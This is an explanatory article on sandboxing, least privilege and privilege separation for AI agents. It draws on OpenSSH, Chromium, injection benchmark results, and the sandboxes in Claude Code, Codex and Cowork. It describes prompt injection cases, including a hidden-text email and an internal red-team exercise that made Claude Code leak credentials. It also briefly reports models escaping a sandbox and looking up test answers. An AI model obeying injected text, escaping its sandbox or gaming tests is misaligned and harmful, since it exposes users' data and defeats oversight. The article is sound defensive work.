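# Sandboxing and Privilege Separation for AI Systems That Handle Code, Settings Changes and Plain Text

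## What an AI component is allowed to do, and why that limits the damage

Sandboxing and privilege separation are computer security methods that limit the harm a program can do when it goes wrong. A sandbox restricts which files, network destinations and system functions the code inside it can access. Privilege separation splits a system into parts, so that the part exposed to untrusted input lacks the permissions that another, smaller part holds. Engineers developed both methods for ordinary software, and AI companies now apply them to products built on language models.

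A language model only produces text. To delete a file or send a message, it needs a program that feeds it text and carries out the requests it writes. The model and that program together make up an AI component. An agent is an AI component that uses tools to take a series of actions, such as running commands or sending messages. For example, software that drafts an email reply for someone to copy and paste is an AI component, and it becomes an agent if it also searches the mailbox and sends the reply.

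### Code, settings and plain text

An AI component writes or runs code, changes settings, and reads plain text. Each can do harm differently, so a restriction that works well on one may have no effect on another.

When someone asks an AI assistant to chart a spreadsheet of household bills, the assistant may write and run a short program that only needs to read one file and save one picture. On an ordinary laptop, however, a program can usually open most of the files its user can, including the tax returns in the next folder, and contact almost any address on the internet. Careless code has the same access as malicious code. A sandbox around the running program limits the damage from both, and nobody has to read the code first.

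Now suppose the same person asks the assistant to silence email notifications at weekends. The same settings page has a switch that forwards all incoming mail to a different address. A sandbox is little help against flipping the wrong switch, because the mail program accepts such changes by design. The mistake is quick to make, and its effect can last for months. Some settings also control what the assistant itself may do later. Settings changes need to be judged by who authorised them, so the restriction has to apply to the mechanism that makes the changes.

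Plain text runs nothing and alters nothing itself, but it can still cause damage when an agent reads it. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes a message with hidden text that tells the agent to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. If the attack works, the agent forwards them as though the user had asked. Text that causes a model to follow instructions its operator or user did not intend is called prompt injection. A virus scanner would not catch it, because the message contains no program. The sender does not need to pick a victim either, since one email sent to a thousand inboxes can work on every agent that summarises it. Anthropic counts any agent as exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. This suggests that the right restriction for text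 is to limit what the component that reads it can do next.

### Permissions, boundaries and blast radius

A privilege is a permission to read, change or run something, which a system outside the model enforces. An instruction to the model such as "never delete anything" does not remove a privilege, because it is only text that the model might not follow. If the operating system denies the agent's account the right to delete, the agent loses that privilege regardless of what text the model reads afterwards.

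Least privilege is the rule that each part of a system gets only the permissions its task needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975 as a design principle for protecting information in computers. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) applies it to an everyday request. A user of GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the job is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but it needs no access to anything else in GitLab or the user's browser session.

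The rule is harder to follow for agents than for phone apps. An app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. In the example, the user may next ask the agent to summarise the issue, which requires different permissions. Wiping the agent's working memory first would be secure, but the agent would lose what it had learned. Keeping the memory means choosing new permissions while text from strangers is still in it. Christodorescu and colleagues treat this as an open research problem.

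A trust boundary is a point in a system where whatever crosses must be checked, and the check must happen before the system uses the material. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes several cases where this check came too late in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Outsiders reported these flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026. Claude Code processed material from a folder, including settings, before asking users whether they trusted the folder. The fix was to ignore such settings until the user said yes.

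A component's blast radius is the most damage it could do if it failed completely. Anthropic splits the risk of an agent into how likely it is to fail and how much damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage has grown because people give capable agents more access. Anthropic now routinely gives its model enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Restricting permissions directly limits the damage, so an agent that can only read a database can be given to many more users than one that can write to the live version, even if both use the same model.

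### The confused deputy

Trustworthy programs with too much authority were a danger long before language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article by Norm Hardy, describes a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write files in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing records were lost.

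The operating system correctly checked that the compiler was allowed to write to the file the user had named, and the compiler put its output there as asked. The problem was that the compiler had authority from both its owner and its user, and had no way to mark which one a given write relied on. Hardy called a program that someone with less authority can cause to misuse its own authority a "confused deputy", and the term is still used.

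An email agent under prompt injection is in the same position. The sender has no access to the mailbox but can use the agent's access by sending it instructions. The agent's case is worse in one respect than that of Hardy's compiler, which let users name an output file in only one place, where a programmer could have added a check. A language model takes in its user's request and a stranger's email as the same kind of input, so any sentence may act as an instruction.

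Forbidding the model to act on anything it reads would not work either. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that agents often need to take direction from what they find. An agent has to read a tool's documentation to use the tool, and an agent summarising one GitLab issue may discover that it depends on another and sensibly summarise both. Prompt injection works in much the same way. It differs in where the text came from and how far the text changed the task, and current agents are poor at establishing where an instruction came from.

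### One limit for three sources of risk

Anthropic sorts the risks from AI agents into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attack. User misuse can be malicious or merely careless, as when someone asks the agent to bypass an annoying check or run a destructive command they do not understand. Model misbehaviour is harm that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen its models break out of a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. More capable models make fewer obvious mistakes, but they are also better at reaching a goal in ways nobody thought to block. External attack covers prompt injection and conventional attacks on the software around the model.

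Defences that work by recognising bad behaviour tend to depend on what is causing it. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a harmful prompt that looked like routine work. The agent sent out login credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The model's safeguards relied on the user's intentions, and here the instruction came from the user, so a filter had nothing unusual to catch. Anthropic concluded that the only effective defence would have been limits in the environment on which files the agent could open and where it could send data.

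Such limits work even when nobody knows what caused the problem. If a password never enters the sandbox, code inside the sandbox cannot leak it, whether a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker was behind the attempt. But a user who can switch the limit off has little protection against their own mistakes, and none against a stranger who persuades them to switch it off. To protect against all three risks, the limit has to be under the control of someone other than the current user.

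### The argument for limiting permissions

The case for building AI products this way comes down to three premises:

1. No training method or filter makes a model refuse every manipulation.
2. A harmful act needs a permission.
3. A system outside the model can enforce permissions.

It follows that limiting a component's permissions limits the damage it can do, though an agent with few permissions may go wrong just as often as one with many. Permissions would cap the damage even if models were perfectly reliable, but hardly anyone would then accept the inconvenience. The premise about manipulation, unlike the other two, therefore bears on whether the cap is worth having. That depends on how often models fail, and there are good measurements of this.

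Anthropic reports that about 0.1% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 achieved the attack's stated goal on Agent Red Teaming, a set of prompt injection tests from the security firm Gray Swan. When an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts, the success rate was around 5–6%. Repetition alone could account for a rise of roughly that size. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

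These are good scores by recent standards. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a Gray Swan benchmark, single attacks on the earlier Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, and attackers with 100 tries succeeded 63% of the time. But attackers can send many messages, and at a rate of 0.1%, an email that reaches a thousand agents succeeds once on average.

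The closest newer figure comes from September 2026. On Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, Anthropic reports for Claude Fable 5.1 an attack success rate of 0.1% on one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after fifteen. The best model from another developer stood at 9.2% after fifteen. It would be a mistake to set the 1.0% beside the 5–6% for Opus 4.7 and read off the progress, because this benchmark allows fewer attempts and draws on a stock of 1,804 existing attacks. Scores also move with the stock. Claude Opus 5 had 2.0% after fifteen attempts in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and 4.8% in the September results, for which Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. (The testing set-up changed as well, so the extra attacks may not explain the whole rise.)

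The results are very different when the attacker is tuned to the test. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each. Its strongest version succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 56.87% of attempts, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Adding a filter that inspects incoming material for injected instructions reduced the rate to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

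Fable 5.1 has a separate safeguard that hands requests touching on cybersecurity to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack in that test went through the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. The requests it kept were not a random sample, so this may not mean that the newest model is close to immune. That question matters less for the argument about permissions, since users get the whole product, including the fallback. Anthropic also calls the test highly permissive, which is fair because real attackers seldom get to practise on the exact system they mean to attack.

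The best evidence on the other side comes from web browsing. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 browser scenarios at ten attempts each. But Anthropic had reused attacks developed against Opus 4.7, so nobody was adapting them to the newer model and its filters. Even if the attempts were independent, zero successes in 1,100 would also be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%.

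OpenAI's results follow a similar pattern. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat and 3.77% of those hidden in content an agent processed. The Decoder notes that OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Newer models have appeared since these tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports injection results similar to or better than those of Opus 5, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 in November.

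Test scores cannot prove that a perfect defence is impossible, but Christodorescu and colleagues offer a more general reason to doubt that one is coming. Conventional security relies on parts that behave the same way every time, such as a hardware setting that stops the processor from running anything stored in a given region of memory. By contrast, if a model correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can use search methods to find the other 1% efficiently. Engineers can prove that some conventional programs will always apply a rule, but nobody can currently prove this for a language model. Christodorescu and colleagues think provable defences built on language models may be impossible. They have not proved this, but the argument requires only that failures will keep happening at some rate, and the published figures support that well.

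There are serious objections to the other two premises, though both seem close to common sense. The permission needed for a harmful act is sometimes one the component also needs for its job, so data can leave by a route the designers opened on purpose. The system that enforces permissions is also software, and it has flaws that a capable model might find.

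## Privilege separation: splitting a program into trusted and untrusted parts

A single flaw in the software that enforces permissions may undo all the limits, so engineers try to keep that software small enough to check thoroughly. Privilege separation does this by giving special permissions only to a small trusted part of the program. The untrusted part handles all input from outside. When it needs something done that it lacks permission to do, it sends a request to the trusted part, which checks the request and either carries it out or rejects it.

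In *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003), Provos, Friedl and Honeyman aim to reduce the amount of code that runs with special permissions without removing any of the program's functions. A mistake in the rest of the code then gives an attacker no new permissions.

### How it differs from related methods

An online shop might run on one program that shows products, displays customers' reviews and charges cards. A sandbox could keep that program away from the company's payroll files, but it has to let the program charge cards, so anyone who takes over the program through a flaw in the review page can charge cards too. Under privilege separation, a second, smaller program charges the cards. The program that displays reviews can only send it an order number, and the smaller program looks up the amount and the customer's consent itself.

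Provos and colleagues saw the same difficulty in services that people log in to. A sandbox does not track what has happened inside the program, such as whether a user has logged in, so it must always permit whatever a logged-in user might need. Privilege separation and sandboxing work well together, and designers often put the untrusted part of a split program in a sandbox.

Least privilege is the rule behind both sandboxing and privilege separation, but it does not specify how to arrange the permissions. The US standards agency NIST includes the rule in its catalogue of security controls, and the text in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* applies it to running programs as well as people. Under that text, organisations should also consider creating extra processes and accounts where the rule requires them, as privilege separation does.

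Separation of duties divides authority among people or roles, so that nobody can abuse it without an accomplice. The same catalogue, in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, gives the example of barring staff who administer access from also administering the audit records. In the shop, one employee might issue refunds and another approve them. This protects against a dishonest employee, whereas privilege separation protects against a faulty program and so could be useful even to an owner with no staff.

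### Design principles from 1975

In 1975 nobody had a method for building large systems without flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* offered eight design principles instead. One of them, least privilege, limits damage and also shortens the investigation afterwards, because fewer programs could have misused a given permission. Four of the others shape how engineers split a program.

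Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. This matters for protection software because ordinary use does not reveal security flaws. If a door opens for the wrong key, the fault may go unnoticed for years, since honest people never try the wrong key. Someone therefore has to inspect the software line by line, which is only practical if there is little of it.

A system with fail-safe defaults refuses access unless a rule permits it. If the designer forgets a rule, a legitimate user cannot get in and complains. In a system that permits everything except what a rule forbids, a forgotten rule lets the wrong person in, and probably nobody reports it.

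Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It also requires reliably identifying the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since.

Separation of privilege means requiring two keys to open one lock, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. Different people or programs can hold the keys, so one accident or successful deception is not enough to open the box. Despite the similar name, this is closer to separation of duties than to privilege separation. The trusted part of a split program may still act alone, and a program can require two keys without being split.

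Saltzer and Schroeder considered the principles warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a closer look. They also described a forerunner of the trusted part, which they called a protected subsystem. Other programs cannot access its data directly and can only call it at designated entry points.

### OpenSSH: a small monitor behind the login

OpenSSH is free software for logging in to a computer over the internet. Its server accepts connections from anyone, so it has to process data from strangers before it can tell who they are. The server also needs the powers of the superuser, the Unix account that can read, change and run anything, to check passwords, sign with its secret key and open a terminal for the user. In earlier versions, a single process (a running program with its own memory) did all this for each connection, so a mistake in the code that read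 network data could give a stranger control of the whole machine.

Provos and colleagues divided the work between two processes. For each connection, a privileged process called the monitor starts an unprivileged one and waits for requests. The unprivileged process gives up file access by moving into an empty directory that it cannot leave or write to, and it switches to a user account with no special rights. It reads from the network only after taking these steps. The operating system keeps unrelated processes out of each other's memory, so an attacker who takes over the unprivileged process does not gain control of the monitor.

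The login proceeds in stages. At each stage the monitor accepts only a few kinds of request, and it shuts down if it receives any other.

| Stage | Requests the monitor accepts |
|---|---|
| Setting up encryption | Supply suitable numbers for the key exchange; sign the exchange with the server's key |
| Identifying the user | Look up whether this user name may log in |
| Proving identity | Check a password, or check a public key and a signature made with it |
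| After login | Renew the encryption keys; open or close a terminal |

The unprivileged process never receives the server's secret key. It sends the monitor a short digest of the exchange, and the monitor returns a signature. The monitor also determines whether a login has succeeded, so an attacker who controls the unprivileged process cannot log in just by reporting success. If the server identifies users by challenge and response, the monitor creates the challenge, stores it and checks the response against it.

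After a successful login, the untrusted part needs more permissions than before because the user has a right to their own files. A process generally cannot switch to another user's account without superuser powers, so the first unprivileged process passes its working data to the monitor and exits. The monitor then starts a new process under the user's account, with exactly the user's permissions. When the new process needs a terminal, the monitor opens one and passes back access to that terminal alone.

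After Provos and colleagues split OpenSSH, about 68% of the code ran without special permissions, counting outside libraries. For OpenSSH's own code the share was 75%, and the monitor took up only 900 lines. The team changed about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000. Logging in took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775.

They estimated from the line counts that two-thirds of programming errors would give an attacker no extra permissions. They presented this as a rough estimate, and it assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code.

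Actual flaws are better evidence. Provos and colleagues discussed five, each of which could have given an attacker superuser powers. The faulty parts were the code that processed network packets, the code for channels, an outside compression library, the passing of Kerberos login tickets, and challenge-response authentication. Privilege separation would have contained all five. The sample is small and the system's designers chose it, but some of the flaws were unknown when they built the split, so they could not have fitted the design to those. The flaw in the compression library was also outside OpenSSH's code, so a review of OpenSSH could not have found it.

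An attacker who takes over the unprivileged process can still connect to other machines on the local network, some of which may trust the server, and use up memory or processor time. Provos and colleagues suggested limiting the connections by restricting the process from outside, which is a form of sandboxing. Their design also depends on the operating system having no flaws that the process could reach. OpenSSH's documentation now describes privilege separation as mandatory, and mail programs such as Postfix divide their work in a similar way.

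### Chromium: separating web pages from the user's files

A web browser has the same problem with far more code. In 2008, Barth, Jackson and Reis, in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, described how Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, divides its work. A rendering engine turns web pages into pictures for the screen, and it runs in a sandbox. A browser kernel manages files, saved passwords, windows and network connections with the user's permissions. (Chromium's engineers now call it the browser process.)

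Barth and colleagues assigned many of the tasks according to which kinds of code had a history of security flaws. For example, image decoders have often had flaws, so the kernel downloads a website's icon but does not decode it. The rendering engine decodes the icon and returns a plain grid of pixels, which the kernel copies to the screen.

File uploads need a different kind of protection because a hijacked rendering engine might try to upload any file on the disk. The kernel itself displays the window where the user picks a file, and it records the choice. The engine can then upload only the files the user has picked, and the browser does not need to ask the user again.

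To evaluate the division, Barth and colleagues worked out where 129 security flaws patched in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari in the year to July 2008 would have fallen in Chromium. Of the 54 that let an attacker run any code, 38 (70%) would have been in the rendering engine, where the sandbox would have limited the damage. Eleven would have been in the browser kernel, and the remaining five did not fit either part. Eight of the eleven occurred because the browser poorly checked what it passed to the operating system. Moving more code into the sandbox would not have helped with those, because the browser has to make such calls somewhere.

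These figures also cast doubt on the assumption that errors are spread evenly. The rendering engine had about a million lines of code and the kernel about 700,000, so the engine had 59% of the code, but it had 78% of the severe flaws that Barth and colleagues could assign to a component. The comparison is rough, since the flaws came from other browsers. Still, it suggests that code that reads untrusted material has more than its share of errors, so moving it out of the trusted part helps more than a line count would indicate.

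The 2008 design protected the user's computer but did little to protect websites from each other. An attacker who took over a rendering engine could read the saved passwords for every site and the cookies that keep users logged in. By default, plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox with the user's full permissions.

Before the first public test version, Barth and colleagues found a flaw that showed the limits of the protection. The engine's XML parser failed to block certain requests from web pages, and the engine passed them on to the kernel. The kernel refused requests for files on the user's disk but fulfilled requests for data from other websites, because it could not distinguish them from the requests that ordinary pages routinely make to load images from other sites. The developers fixed the parser before release.

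Chromium later narrowed this gap with Site Isolation, which limits a rendering process to a single site. The browser process can then refuse a request for another site's data, as Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation* explains. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* lists the remaining gaps. To save resources on Android, only some sites get their own process, generally those where the user has entered a password. The built-in developer tools can act for any site on the page, and the browser process trusts them completely. The browser process still has no sandbox, according to Chromium's *Security for Agents*, a guide for AI agents that search the code for bugs.

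### What makes a separation real

Splitting a program into two processes does not guarantee any protection. The designs of OpenSSH and Chromium suggest that protection depends on whether the trusted part is small, the interface between the parts is narrow, and the trusted part checks each request itself.

The size of the trusted part matters because any line of it may contain a flaw that defeats the protection. OpenSSH had about 8,400 privileged lines. Chromium's kernel had more than eighty times as many, far too many for the close inspection that Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind. Chromium's engineers compensate by restricting what privileged code may do. Their guideline, *The Rule Of 2*, allows code to combine at most two of three hazards: untrustworthy input, high privilege, and a programming language that permits memory errors. They acknowledge that some existing code breaks the rule.

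A narrow interface leaves an attacker few ways to influence the trusted part. The form of the data matters as well as the number of request types. Chromium's browser kernel accepts a grid of pixels instead of an image file because the code that reads such simple data is less likely to contain mistakes.

The check must cover what a request would do, because a well-formed request can still be harmful. For example, a file path may be safe to parse but point to a private folder. The check must also rely on facts that the untrusted part cannot alter. OpenSSH's monitor keeps its own record of how far the login has got, and Chromium's browser process keeps its own record of which site each rendering process belongs to. Chrome's *The Chromium Chronicle #5* advises anyone writing code for the browser process to assume that an attacker already controls all the other processes.

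A harder case for the test is a monitor that accepts one kind of request, "run this command", and runs whatever command it receives. It protects nothing, because an attacker who controls the untrusted part can use all of the monitor's permissions. Yet it might be only twenty lines long, and it has less code and fewer kinds of request than OpenSSH. Like Hardy's compiler, it is a confused deputy, but without even the compiler's limits. An interface is therefore narrow only if its requests can cause few effects, however few kinds of request it accepts.

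Adding checks to this monitor may not make it safe. An attacker can pass a check that each command is correctly written, and can also pass a check for a note that the user has logged in if the untrusted part supplies that note. It would help to replace the general request with specific ones, such as opening a terminal for the user who has just logged in. The effects of such a request are acceptable even if an attacker sends it.

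Many real systems fall between OpenSSH and this monitor. Chromium's 2008 browser kernel refused most requests for local files but fetched any web address a rendering engine requested, so it separated the engine from the user's disk but hardly from the web. It makes more sense to apply the test to each permission than to a whole system.

### When the untrusted part is a language model

The designers of OpenSSH could list every permitted request because a login always follows the same protocol, but an agent's tasks vary too much for that. Designers can still list the types of request an agent may make, but they can tell little about the harm from the type. Checking a password has much the same effect whatever the password is, while sending an email may be exactly what the user wanted or may leak a month of accounts to a stranger.

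To tell the two emails apart, the trusted part has to determine what the user meant. The user expressed this in ordinary language, which fixed rules interpret badly. A language model could interpret it better, but the trusted part would then be as unreliable as the model. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that many existing agents already have this problem because their security depends on the model's own behaviour.

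A model is also easier to take over than an ordinary program. An attacker needs a programming error to control OpenSSH's unprivileged process, but can control a model through prompt injection using only text. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* tell programmers to assume that anyone who controls any of a model's input controls all of its output. They also rule out using a model to clean up untrusted data. On this view, the model belongs on the untrusted side of the split, along with the process that reads from the network.

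Designers also have to decide at what level to check requests. Many browser agents work by clicking and typing, but a rule about clicks is of little use when one click may open a menu and another may confirm a payment. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a research system that instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites. These messages show what a click does, but the system relies on website developers to supply information about the messages.

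Even when an agent's tools run in separate processes, their results go into the same context, the text that the model works from, so a web page from one step can influence an email in the next. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) examined several agents and found no deliberate equivalent of process isolation. The paper argues that each tool call could receive only the data it needs. Other designs divide reading and acting between two models, an approach that *Twin Agent* (2026) traces to Provos and colleagues.

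If nobody can list the permitted requests in advance, a system can write a list for each task. In *Trident* (2026), a model that never receives untrusted data writes the policy, and conventional software checks the output of every model.

Chrome's agent applies a related idea to websites. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a gate that decides, for each task, which sites the agent may read and which of those it may also click and type on. An agent ordering the ingredients for a recipe might be able to read the recipe site but act only on the grocer's. The gate receives no web content, so a malicious page cannot send it instructions directly, but it relies partly on a model to judge which sites are relevant. Other limits are fixed. The agent needs the user's confirmation before it opens any site on a list of sensitive ones, and the model has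 no direct access to stored passwords. Google started with a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act.

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of putting a gate between an agent and the operating system. The design separates the roles of planner, policy gate, executor and auditor. The planner must submit a structured request rather than a free-form command, and each approval works only once, for the exact bytes that will run. On a benchmark of 313 cases, attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when actions ran directly and 7.7% of the time with the gate in place. Jing also ran 66 of the test payloads against the real implementation and found a similar overall rate, 7.6%, but many individual cases came out differently, so the benchmark is a better guide to the average than to any particular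 attack.

The gate also wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate actions. OpenSSH's monitor largely avoids this problem because the login protocol defines which requests are legitimate at each stage. A gate for an agent has no such protocol, and stricter rules that stopped more attacks would probably also refuse more of the user's legitimate actions.

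## Isolated environments for running code

A sandbox lets any command run, so nobody has to list the legitimate ones in advance, whereas a gate such as Jing's has to classify every action and gets some wrong. The sandbox's limits must hold whatever the code does, so engineers design it as if all the code inside were hostile.

### Why an agent's code counts as untrusted

An agent often runs code before anyone has read it. The model writes some of this code, and may make a mistake or follow injected instructions. Other people wrote the rest. If a user asks for a calendar on a website, the agent may download a ready-made package, which brings in more packages by other authors, and some of these run scripts during installation. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a guide for Claude Code users, lists harmful packages and compromised build scripts as threats alongside prompt injection.

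Reading a command before it runs reveals little about what it will do. In a JavaScript project, "npm test" runs whatever the project defines as its tests, which could check a calculator or delete a folder. Rules that match the text of a command have the same weakness. UT Austin's course slides *Permissions and sandboxing* point out that a rule against one delete command does not stop a script that deletes files. The operating system can enforce a limit more effectively because the script has to go through it to delete anything.

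### Permission prompts and sandboxes

A permission prompt lets the user decide whether a command may start. Without a sandbox, an approved command has all the access of the user's account. A sandbox limits what the command can do once it is running. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes how Codex, the company's programming agent, uses both controls. The sandbox sets a boundary, and a separate approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask before crossing it.

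Permission prompts alone did not work well for Claude Code. At launch, it could read files freely but asked before every write, shell command and network connection. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and Anthropic noticed within weeks that people paid less attention as the requests piled up. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which commands could run largely without prompts, and prompts fell by 84%. The high approval rate does not prove that users were careless, since most commands from a programming agent are presumably harmless, but it does mean a dangerous request usually follows many harmless ones.

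Containers and virtual machines are two ways of building a sandbox, and they differ in which kernel they use. The kernel is the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and handles every program's requests. A container is a group of programs with its own set of files, and it runs on the host computer's kernel. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. A process sandbox is simpler than either, because the program runs in the host's ordinary environment and the host's kernel blocks some of its requests.

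### From rules on a process to a separate machine

A program must make a system call to the kernel to open a file or a network connection. Linux has several hundred kinds of system calls. The strength of a sandbox depends largely on which kernel receives the calls and how many of them get through.

For process sandboxes, macOS comes with a system called Seatbelt. A profile lists what a process may do, and the kernel checks the process's requests against the list. Linux has several tools that developers combine:

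- Bubblewrap gives a process its own view of the disk, in which some folders are missing and others are read-only.
- Seccomp filters system calls by type, so a process can lose the ability to open network connections, for example.
- Landlock lets an ordinary process give up access to parts of the disk, for itself and for every program it starts.

The combinations of sandboxing mechanisms change quickly. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) described Codex on Linux as using Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to block network access. By mid-2026, Codex used bubblewrap and seccomp, with Landlock as a fallback for older or restricted systems, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*.

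Code in a process sandbox can reach the rest of the host if the kernel has a flaw or the sandbox's rules leave a gap. Anthropic warns against letting sandboxed commands write to folders that hold programs or start-up files, because something else may later run those files outside the sandbox. A process sandbox needs little setup, and Anthropic called the slowdown minimal, with some file operations slightly slower. The main inconvenience is that some tools do not work. For example, Docker, a popular program for running containers, is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox.

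Containers use many of the same kernel features as bubblewrap, so a container is not automatically a stronger barrier than a strict process sandbox. It does start out safer, because a new container has none of the user's files until somebody connects a folder to it, whereas a process sandbox often starts with access to the user's whole disk and then restricts it. A kernel flaw or a careless connection could still let code out. For instance, if someone gives the container access to the host's own Docker controls, the agent can use them to reach everything else. A container also takes a moment to start, and somebody has to prepare the software inside it.

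Google's gVisor places a user-space kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host's kernel. It handles most of the container's system calls itself and makes only a restricted set of its own calls to the host. An attacker who exploits a flaw in gVisor therefore controls a program with few permissions, and normally needs another flaw to get further. OpenSSH's unprivileged process limits an attacker in a similar way. The extra layer makes system calls slower, so a program that opens thousands of small files slows down more than one that mostly calculates. Some software fails because gVisor does not reproduce every feature of Linux.

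An attacker who takes over the kernel of a virtual machine still controls only that virtual machine. To get out, the attacker needs a flaw in the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), in the virtual devices it provides, or in the processor. Amazon built Firecracker to run short jobs from many customers on shared hardware. It provides only a few virtual devices, so its machines start quickly and expose little code to attack. A full virtual machine supports more kinds of software, but it starts more slowly and uses more memory and disk space.

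| Kind | Shared with the host | What must fail for code to reach the host | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Kernel, and all files the rules leave open | The kernel or the rules | Little delay; some tools do not work |
| Container | Kernel, and any connected folders | The kernel, or a careless connection | Short start-up; software to prepare |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | Kernel, through a restricted set of calls | gVisor, and then the host's kernel or the limits on gVisor | Slower system calls; some software fails |
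| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | Hardware, and any connected folders | The hypervisor, a virtual device or the processor | A kernel to start and memory to reserve for each machine |
| Full virtual machine | Hardware, and any connected folders | The hypervisor, a virtual device or the processor | Slower start-up; more memory, disk space and battery use |

A full virtual machine probably doesn't isolate code any better than a small one, since each extra virtual device adds code that may contain a flaw. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* puts both in one category, which it calls the strongest separation.

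### Server containers and process sandboxes in use

When Claude runs code in claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, not on the user's computer. Anthropic is mainly protecting its own systems, and its customers from one another. Before launch, it focused its review on the newer parts its engineers had built around gVisor and seccomp, because those two had already withstood years of attacks. The potential damage is small, but Claude loses its workspace after each session and cannot open files on the user's disk.

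Claude Code needs access to the user's files, so it runs on the user's computer and relies on a process sandbox built on Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The sandbox is off by default, and users turn it on with a command. Sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer but can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. They have no direct network access, and each new destination normally needs approval. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux.

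If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. In the ordinary mode the user decides, unless an earlier rule already allows that command. Users and administrators can turn these retries off. Anthropic thinks developers can be trusted with such decisions because they understand shell commands and already run strangers' code several times a week. Developers may have this knowledge, but the 93% approval rate casts doubt on how often they use it.

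Codex, by contrast, turns its sandbox on by default. It has three modes:

- In read-only mode, Codex can look at files but needs approval to edit them or run commands.
- In workspace-write mode, it can also edit files and run routine commands in the project folder.
- Full-access mode removes the sandbox, and OpenAI puts the word "danger" in its name.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex, when it starts, recommends workspace-write mode for folders under version control, where a user can undo bad edits, and read-only mode for other folders. Network access is off by default in both modes. OpenAI is also testing permission profiles, a replacement for the modes that can forbid reading particular files as well as writing to them. Profiles do not combine with the old sandbox modes, and Codex normally ignores a profile if the user's settings still include one of those modes.

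The two products also behave differently when a sandbox does not work. If Codex cannot enforce the chosen rules on macOS, it refuses to run the command. Claude Code, by default, runs commands without a sandbox if a required component is missing. Anthropic offers a setting that makes Claude Code exit instead, and recommends it for organisations that require sandboxing. Refusing to run is more consistent with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

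### Virtual machines for agents

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. Its users are less likely to understand a shell command, so Anthropic did not want their safety to depend on their ability to judge one. The first version ran entirely inside a full virtual machine on the user's computer. On the user's disk, the virtual machine could access only the folder the user had chosen and a Claude settings folder. Two of its six main isolation mechanisms operated outside its kernel, so they would have kept working even if an attacker had taken full control of the virtual machine.

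Cowork's first version had one advantage over Claude Code because none of its components had the authority to exempt a command from the sandbox's limits. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the limits to each command, and a persuasive prompt or a tired user can lead it to make an exception.

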